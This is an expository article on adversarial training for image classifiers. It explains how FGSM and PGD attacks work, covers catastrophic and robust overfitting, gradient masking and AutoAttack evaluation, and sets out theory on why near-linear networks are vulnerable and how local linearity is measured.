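# Local linearity, non-robust features and catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training

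## Adversarial training and the sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training trains neural networks to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. During training, an attack alters each image to increase the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image and its correct label. The attack takes most of the computation, since a careful one needs many passes through the network for every image. A faster version of the method uses a single-step attack. It often works well for a while, but the network can then lose nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks within one or two epochs (passes over the training data), while still resisting the single-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better Than Free*.

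### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which adds a faint pattern resembling noise to a photograph of a panda. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph correctly with 57.7% confidence, but labelled the changed one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two look the same to a human. GoogLeNet classified the pattern alone as a nematode, a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden picture of a gibbon.

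The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one unit becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker move each number by up to 8 units, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each number separately (an ℓ∞ limit), so the attacker can change all of them by the full budget at once. In CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs used in most of this research, each image is 32 by 32 pixels, which gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust.

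### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \right)$$

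Here x is an image, y is its label and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on an image with a perturbation the budget allows. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding the weights that make the average of these losses as low as possible. If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

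That guarantee depends on finding the maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that computing the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works, and training has to use an approximation. This also affects the outer problem, because the weights adapt to whatever perturbations the attack returns. Mądry and colleagues justify the weight update by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and a true maximum. Neither assumption holds exactly for their networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. If the attack returns harmless perturbations, the update has little to do with the worst-case loss.

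### One gradient step or many

The cheapest approximation pretends that the loss is linear in the input. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: one number per colour value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. If the loss is nearly linear around x, then

$$\ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The first term does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. The budget limits each δᵢ separately, which means that the attacker can maximise the sum term by term, moving a value up by ε where its gradient is positive and down by ε where it is negative:

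$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the panda example. The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The answer is exact when the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, as it is for logistic regression, a classifier that depends only on a weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with an ε of 0.25 on a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM relies on the assumption of local linearity, meaning that the loss is close to a linear function of the input within the perturbation budget.

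Projected gradient descent, or PGD, makes the same bet over much shorter distances and checks the gradient again after each one:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Where a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
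5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

The method increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

Computing a gradient takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. After the attack, training needs one more such pair on the perturbed image to update the weights. Ordinary training thus uses one pair per image, FGSM training two, seven-step PGD training eight, and ten-step PGD training eleven. On the same graphics card, Wong and colleagues needed 25 seconds per epoch with FGSM and 105 with seven-step PGD, a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from these counts. The saving is still substantial in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a comparison of more than twenty methods, where training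 CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD.

### Measuring robustness

Researchers report two figures for a trained network. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack. The attack's name matters because an image that survives one attack may still have an adversarial example that this attack missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser limit.

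Wong and colleagues tested robustness with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts. Each restart starts the attack from a new random point, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. This takes up to 500 gradients per image, while FGSM uses one in training.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), is a stricter standard. It combines four attacks whose settings stay fixed for every model, so that nobody can tune them badly. Two are forms of PGD that begin with a step of 2ε, halve it when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between the network's output scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square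 Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

AutoAttack uses a variety of attacks because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack and make the model look robust when it isn't. The simplest way to produce this effect is to multiply all of a network's output scores by a large constant. This changes no predictions, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability of the predicted class now rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to 0, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a similar effect in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

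They re-tested 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Weak testing has continued since AutoAttack was introduced. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a recent defence whose original evaluation was also too weak to trust, a problem that two existing tests for gradient masking would have exposed.

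Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), distinguish two kinds of gradient masking. Some defences mask gradients by construction, for instance by adding an operation that has no derivative. In other cases training itself produces the masking, as the network learns weights whose gradients point the wrong way. Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training is an example of the second kind.

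### The collapse during FGSM training

FGSM training looked promising at first. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that it cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though this tested the classifier only against the attack used to train it. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack networks trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets and found no robustness. They observed that at smaller budgets the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. Most researchers concluded that the single-step method was too weak to be useful.

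Wong and colleagues revisited the question in 2020, training a mid-sized network, an 18-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every run in the table below sped up training in the same two ways, with a learning rate that rises and then falls and with reduced-precision arithmetic.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts) | Minutes |
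|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The first row shows catastrophic overfitting, although its clean accuracy is the highest in the table. The network becomes moderately robust before its robust accuracy drops to zero over a couple of epochs. In a similar run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy against FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement. Such networks reach about 86.7% on unmodified images, so the FGSM perturbations had practically stopped reducing accuracy.

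The collapse shows up on the training images as well as the test images, so "overfitting" here means fitting one particular attack too closely and has little to do with memorising a data set. Detecting the failure therefore takes little computation. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy suddenly fell, which is how they obtained the second row. They also found that PGD pushed most colour values near the limit of the budget on a healthy network, but left more of them between zero and the limit on a collapsed one. FGSM always uses the full budget, and Wong and colleagues suggested that the network had become robust only at the few perturbation sizes it had met in training.

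The paper became known for the result in the third row. Starting each attack from a random point prevented the collapse at this budget, and FGSM training then reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes, or nearly 83 hours, on the same hardware. Most of that gap is due to the accelerations, which cut PGD training to 17.5 minutes for the same 45%. Replacing PGD with FGSM then made training almost three times faster. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the method reached 43% at a budget of 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for the fastest earlier method.

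The robustness was mostly genuine. AutoAttack later lowered the 46.06% to 43.21%, a small drop compared with others on Croce and Hein's list. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, where exact calculation is feasible, Wong and colleagues proved 96.8% of test images safe at a budget of 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Training on a one-step attack can evidently produce robust networks, as long as the attack keeps working.

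Single-step training is still unreliable from run to run. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the best single-step methods come within about half a percentage point of the best PGD variant on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in less than half the time. But three runs of one single-step method, ELLE, averaged 47.19% accuracy against 50-step PGD and only 32.46% against AutoAttack, and the AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points. Pan and Yao take this spread as a sign that the method is susceptible to catastrophic overfitting. The averages and deviations would fit two sound runs and a third with about 37% accuracy against PGD and about 3% against AutoAttack. If so, even a 50-step PGD evaluation can miss most of a collapse in robustness.

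### Robust overfitting, a different decline

PGD training has a different failure, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while accuracy on the attacked training images kept improving. They found robust overfitting on four image datasets. Stopping training at the peak worked as well as almost any other remedy they tried.

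Robust overfitting is ordinary overfitting on attacked images. The network does worse on new images against the same attack used in training, and no test on the training set will reveal it. A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately, even on the training images. The two can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM on the long schedule, the network collapsed. With a smaller attack step it did not collapse, but its robust accuracy still fell gradually from 46.3% to 40.2%. A shortage of data or too long a schedule might explain that gradual decline, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 40% to zero around a single epoch.

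Catastrophic overfitting therefore needs its own explanation, which must answer two questions. The first is why a single gradient step stops finding harmful perturbations after finding them for twenty epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion connect the change to an abrupt loss of local linearity, which they measured as a fall in the agreement between gradients at neighbouring points. The second question is what in the images, or in the way the network learns from them, drives the network towards weights at which the loss is no longer close to linear.

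## Why near-linear networks are vulnerable to small perturbations

FGSM is accurate only where the loss is nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linearity is also the main reason neural networks have adversarial examples. Researchers had tended to blame non-linearity. Szegedy and colleagues, who reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, suggested that highly non-linear networks create tiny pockets of misclassified points scattered throughout image space, like the rational numbers among the reals. Under the linear explanation, a model that only computes a weighted sum of many terms can have adversarial examples.

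### Many small changes to one sum

A linear two-class classifier computes a score from the n colour values of an image, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and picks the class by the sign of the score. By the same reasoning as for FGSM, the worst perturbation that changes each value by at most ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. For a given m, the drop grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each value stays at ε.

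For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one colour value by ε moves the score by only 0.0003, but changing all of them in the worst direction moves it by 0.96. If each value is instead equally likely to go up or down by ε, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The attack is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times as effective as random noise of the same size, which is why a classifier can tolerate noisy images and still fail on adversarial ones. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has four times as many values, the worst-case change quadruples to 3.9, while the typical effect of noise only doubles to 0.035.

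A similar calculation works for other limits. If the attacker may move the image only a fixed Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the best step is along w, and the fall equals that distance times the Euclidean length of w. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, derives the general rule and still presents it as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are not just numerical accidents.

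### Evidence that trained networks behave this way

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network, though not itself a weighted sum, behaves like one over short distances because engineers favor designs that respond fairly linearly, which are easier to train. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network consists of linear pieces. Others use sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, and engineers tune these to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

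The success of FGSM was their main experimental evidence. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 gave a softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. This classifier is linear apart from a last step that turns scores into probabilities. A deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of FGSM examples at an ε of 0.1, and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. (Preprocessing had rescaled those images, so this ε was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values.)

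These results show that the loss rises far enough in one direction to change the label, but a curved loss could do that too, so they don't establish linearity on their own. A more direct test tracked one network's ten class scores as the FGSM perturbation of a handwritten 4 grew. The scores formed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, although the test covered only one image.

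The linear explanation also offers a reason for transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network fools another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, the same perturbation should fool them all in similar ways. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and showed them to a softmax classifier and to an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points. When the softmax classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. The gap supports a linear component in the deep network's mistakes, but the RBF figure is well above chance, so something other than linearity probably also contributes. An average of twelve networks still misclassified 87.9% of examples designed to fool only one of them.

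### Does high dimension matter?

The main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) is that εmn means little until it is compared with the score, which is also a sum of n terms. Suppose that the colour values in the example above, measured from their average, are all +0.25 or −0.25. If their signs match the signs of the weights, the score is 7.68, and an attack that moves it by 0.96 removes only an eighth of it. Doubling n doubles both numbers, so the attacker gains nothing. If the signs of the image and the weights are unrelated, most terms cancel and the score is typically about 0.14, so the same attack easily reverses its sign. In that case the score grows only with √n while the attack's effect grows with n, so extra dimensions help the attacker.

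Tanay and Griffin assumed that the score grows in proportion to n, and tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The altered digits looked equally distorted. So adding pixels does not by itself make a classifier more fragile. But enlarging a picture mostly repeats its existing content, and neighbouring pixels get similar weights. Under these conditions, the score grows as fast as the change an attack can make to it.

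They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise on its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. An attacker who follows these weights has to turn a black right half grey and then white, which moves the image into the other class. This disproves the general claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. It does not contradict their weaker claim that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

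Tanay and Griffin argue that a classifier's vulnerability depends on the angle of the boundary between the classes. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance while hardly changing how it classifies the images, because no images lie far out in that direction. But the tilted boundary passes much closer to every image. In one of their calculations, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of images, but it reduces the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

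In their experiments, how far the boundary tilted depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. With a strong penalty, the classifier approached one that compares an image with the average of each class. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilted to fit accidents of the training data, and small perturbations could then cross it. The arithmetic of the weighted sum still holds under this account, but the classifier is vulnerable only if it has substantial weight in directions along which the images barely vary.

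### Random networks are nearly linear

An untrained network meets that condition because its weights are random. Take a linear score with random weights w and an image x with d colour values. The distance from x to the nearest point where the score changes sign is |w·x|/‖w‖, where the double bars denote Euclidean length. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given image, so this distance is about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.8% of the image's length. If every colour value is 0.5, the image has length 27.7, so a step of about 0.5 is enough to change the sign. An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255 is longer, at 1.74.

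Several theorems extend this calculation to random neural networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the score

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where k is the number of hidden neurons, ψ is their response function, the entries of each wⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random. They scaled the image to length √d. The score and the length of its gradient then both stay roughly constant as d grows. For a smooth ψ, the gradient changes by at most about R/√d, up to logarithmic factors, when the image moves a distance R. Crossing zero takes a step of roughly constant length, over which the gradient is almost fixed. So one step along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the score towards zero, changes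 the sign with high probability. (With two classes, the gradient of the loss lies along the same line as the gradient of the score.)

ReLU networks need a different argument, because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Only active neurons contribute to the gradient, each adding aⱼwⱼ/√k. A neuron's input is typically about 1, and a step of length 1 changes it by about 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10, so only neurons whose input was already close to zero can switch. For a direction chosen independently of the weights, about 0.6% of neurons switch. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the gradient changes by only about a tenth of its length. An attacker uses the weights to choose a direction, so Bubeck and colleagues had to bound the change for all directions at once. They used a fine grid of directions, which required some conditions on the network's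 width.

In simulations with one hidden layer, every input had an adversarial example along the gradient once d and k exceeded about 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger d and k.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They used many small gradient steps and required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the one-step result for any fixed depth. Results for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, took longer because these networks reuse the same weights across the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proved that they also have adversarial examples, but at a larger distance than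 necessary and without a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about ‖x‖/√d and showed that a single step is enough to reach it, though only for smooth response functions, which exclude the ReLU.

| Theorem | Random networks | Attack | Condition on widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | many small steps | each layer much narrower than the last |
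| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | one step | somewhat wider than the input, but not exponentially wide |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, any fixed depth | one step | narrowest layer not too small compared with the logarithm of the widest |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth, fixed depth | one step | little growth in width between layers |

In all four cases the perturbation has length about ‖x‖/√d, up to constants and, for Daniely and Schacham, logarithmic factors. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the restriction to fixed depth matters, because some very deep random networks compute an almost constant function, which leaves an attacker no other class to reach.

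These theorems also help answer an objection in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network divides image space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The paper reports that the line from an image to its FGSM example crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does, and concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. The assumption is false as a claim about exact linearity, but a one-step attack only needs the gradient to change little compared with its length. In a network with random weights, the gradient meets this requirement even though the line crosses many region boundaries. The extra crossings in the FGSM direction do suggest that trained networks are less linear in that direction than in others, and a theorem about random weights can't rule this out.

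### From random weights to trained ones

Training changes the weights, so properties of random networks may not carry over to trained ones. Daniely and Schacham checked this on a small scale by training networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled each image to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and for most images gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away.

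*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies wide networks with one hidden layer whose weights barely move during training. In this "lazy" regime, each neuron's weights stay within about 1/√k of their starting values, where k is again the number of hidden neurons. Such networks can learn to classify well, but the paper proves that one gradient step of relative size about 1/√d still fools them. The theorem holds for every set of weights in this regime at once, so adversarial training can't help unless it moves the weights further.

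Their experiments fit this. They trained networks with PGD to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and after each update pulled the weights back if they had moved more than a set distance from their starting point. Robust accuracy fell sharply once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d of the image's length. At a fixed perturbation of 0.2, accuracy against PGD dropped to zero when the weights had to stay close to their starting point, but the networks became fully robust to PGD when the permitted distance rose slightly above 25/√k. The task was easy, but the results suggest that networks have to leave the nearly linear neighbourhood of their starting weights to become robust.

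Ordinary training that leaves this neighbourhood can still produce a vulnerable network. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied training images that are almost perpendicular to one another, each of length √d. They constructed a robust ReLU network with one neuron per training image, each inactive on all the other images. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of √d. They also proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps shrink to zero, leads to much less robust networks. Adding up the training images of one class and subtracting those of the other gives a single direction along which a perturbation can change the trained network's answer on every training image. With about d images that are close enough to perpendicular, the length of the perturbation needed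 stays constant as d grows.

Because this direction depends only on the training data, it also works on every network of this type that gradient flow might reach. This gives a second explanation of transfer, which doesn't require the networks to resemble a linear classifier. The proof only covers a limited number of training images, but in experiments the same perturbation changed the predicted labels of almost all images even with far more training images than dimensions. *Feature Averaging* (2024) identifies a related mechanism. In similar settings, gradient descent tends to give each neuron a weighted average of the useful features, which makes the network less robust than one that keeps the features separate.

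*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) describes another case of boundary tilting. Suppose all training images lie in a flat subspace. The gradient for each first-layer neuron is then a combination of training images, so training never changes the weights in directions perpendicular to the subspace. The weights keep their random starting values in those directions, and the network stays sensitive to changes that no training image contains. If there are enough of these directions relative to the number of neurons, a small perturbation along them changes the network's answer.

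Real images come close to this situation. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. Melamed and colleagues found that starting with smaller weights, or penalising large ones, made their networks more robust in the unused directions, which is consistent with what Tanay and Griffin had seen with regularisation. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works partly by removing this tilt.

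The results for trained networks cover only networks with one hidden layer and simplified data, so they don't show that leftover random weights or averaged features are the main cause of vulnerability in a large image classifier. They also don't rule out a role for patterns in real images that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Why a non-linear network is not necessarily safe

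If linearity caused all adversarial examples, more non-linear networks should be safe. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an RBF network, which is more non-linear. It still misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples of handwritten digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. They could not build deeper networks with similar resistance, because the ones they tried fitted even the training data poorly.

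Adversarial examples can exist without near-linearity, but a one-step attack works reliably only if the loss is nearly linear. Suppose that the loss along some direction changes by 0.2t − t³ when the image moves by t, and that the budget allows any t from −1 to 1. The slope at the original image is positive, so a one-step attack moves to t = 1, where the loss is 0.8 lower. Because of the curvature, the attack misses the harmful perturbation at t = −1, where the loss is 0.8 higher.

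Daniely and Schacham prove their theorem by showing that the gradient stays above a minimum length throughout a small region around the image, without relying on the gradient being constant. An attacker who recomputes the gradient after each small step can then keep pushing the score towards zero, even if the gradient's direction changes.

FGSM-trained networks that resist only one-step attacks show that this gap occurs in practice, and Bubeck and colleagues note that they remain hard to explain theoretically. Near-linearity can explain why one step is enough to fool an ordinary network. If training makes the loss more curved, the one-step attack may fail even though the network is just as vulnerable.

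## When a one-step attack is accurate, and how local linearity is measured

The accuracy of a one-step attack depends on how much the gradient changes between the original image and the edge of the budget.

### When FGSM finds the worst perturbation

When an image moves from x to x + δ, the change in its loss is the sum of all the slopes along the way:

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla\ell(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt .$$

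If the gradient equals g at every point within the budget, the integral is g·δ, which FGSM maximises exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give a constant gradient as the condition that guarantees an optimal attack.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it is also exact when the gradient varies, provided every component keeps its sign throughout the budget. The loss then rises all the way as each colour value moves in the direction FGSM picks. Logistic regression is strictly an example of this case rather than of a constant gradient, because the gradient of its loss gets shorter as the model becomes more confident but always points the same way.

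Other one-step attacks rely on the same assumption. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training also collapses with a single step of DeepFool. This attack treats the classifier as linear and moves the image towards the nearest predicted boundary.

### How the error grows with curvature and distance

If the gradient does change, a second-order Taylor expansion gives a better approximation:

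$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta .$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. The last term is approximately the error of the linear prediction. (Andriushchenko and Flammarion print the expansion without the ½, which doesn't affect their argument.) If λ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, the size of the last term is at most ½λ‖δ‖².

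The predicted rise in loss grows in proportion to the length of the perturbation, while the error grows with its square, so halving the budget halves the predicted rise but quarters the error. The length is Euclidean, so it depends on how many colour values change as well as by how much. A full FGSM perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 has a squared length of about 3.0, so with λ = 1 the error can reach 1.5. If the attack changed only a quarter of the values, each by 8/255, the error would be at most 0.38.

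Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the actual loss with the linear prediction on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. They took perturbations at the full budget and set various fractions of the components to zero, which changed the Euclidean length but not the largest change to any colour value. The prediction error depended strongly on the Euclidean length, both for an ordinary network and for one trained with PGD. The error was also much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones of the same size.

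*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. This suggests that an attack that follows the gradient tends to move the image in a direction where the loss curves unusually sharply.

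### When the attack steps too far

Suppose only one colour value can change, and changing it by δ changes the loss by aδ − ½hδ², where a is the slope at the original image and h measures how strongly the loss curves downward. Let a be 1 and the budget ε be 8/255, or about 0.0314. FGSM moves to δ = ε.

The loss peaks at δ = a/h. When h is below a/ε, or about 32, the peak lies outside the budget and FGSM is exact, even though the loss is not linear. Above 32, the peak lies inside the budget and FGSM overshoots it. FGSM changes the loss by aε − ½hε², which reaches zero at h = 2a/ε, or about 64, and is negative above that, so the attack then lowers the loss.

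| Bend h | Worst change within the budget | Rise in loss there | Rise in loss at the FGSM point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/255 | 0.0314 | 0.0314 |
| 16 | 8/255 | 0.0235 | 0.0235 |
| 48 | 5.3/255 | 0.0104 | 0.0078 |
| 64 | 4.0/255 | 0.0078 | −0.0001 |
| 128 | 2.0/255 | 0.0039 | −0.0316 |

The largest possible rise in loss also shrinks as h grows, so some of the apparent gain in robustness is real. But when FGSM no longer raises the loss, a perturbation half as large still raises it by a quarter of what the linear approximation predicts for the full step. If the loss is steep, that can be enough to change the predicted label. For example, suppose a is 100, h is 6,400, and a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 80%. The probability is 81% at the FGSM point but 37% at half the budget, where the network misclassifies the image. An FGSM test would count this image as robust,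 and FGSM training would never include the perturbation that causes the error.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive the general version for whole images. Write p for the signs of the gradient, so that FGSM moves the image along p. If the loss is quadratic and bends downward in this direction, it peaks at a step of

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{-\,p^{\top}Hp},$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. With a single colour value this reduces to a/h. If the loss bends upward instead, pᵀHp is positive and the best step along p is the full budget. FGSM then underestimates the damage but doesn't overshoot.

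Upward curvature in the loss makes a network more vulnerable than you would expect from its gradient alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the shortest perturbation that raises a quadratic loss by a given amount. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and points in the direction of greatest curvature. Raising the loss by 1 takes a perturbation of length 1 if the loss is linear, but only 0.36 if it has an upward curvature of 10.

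Overshooting also happens in real networks. Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network, trained with a budget of 8/255, using FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. A single quadratic curve can't describe a loss that rises and falls like this across the budget, though it may work close to the image.

Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, counted the training images whose loss falls when the attack takes its step. They trained a network with FGSM from a random start and a budget of 16/255. A few such images existed before the collapse, but their number was about 19 times as high in the epoch when the collapse began and about 66 times as high one epoch later. Counting them needs no extra gradients, because training computes both losses anyway. But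 the count misses milder overshooting, such as when h is between 32 and 64 in the example with a slope of 1, where FGSM steps over the peak but still raises the loss.

### Measures of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η away:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\right].$$

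Each component of η is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. The cosine between the gradients at the two points is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and close to 0 if the gradients are almost perpendicular. Measuring it takes one gradient per image beyond the one FGSM needs. The cosine suits FGSM because both ignore the gradient's length.

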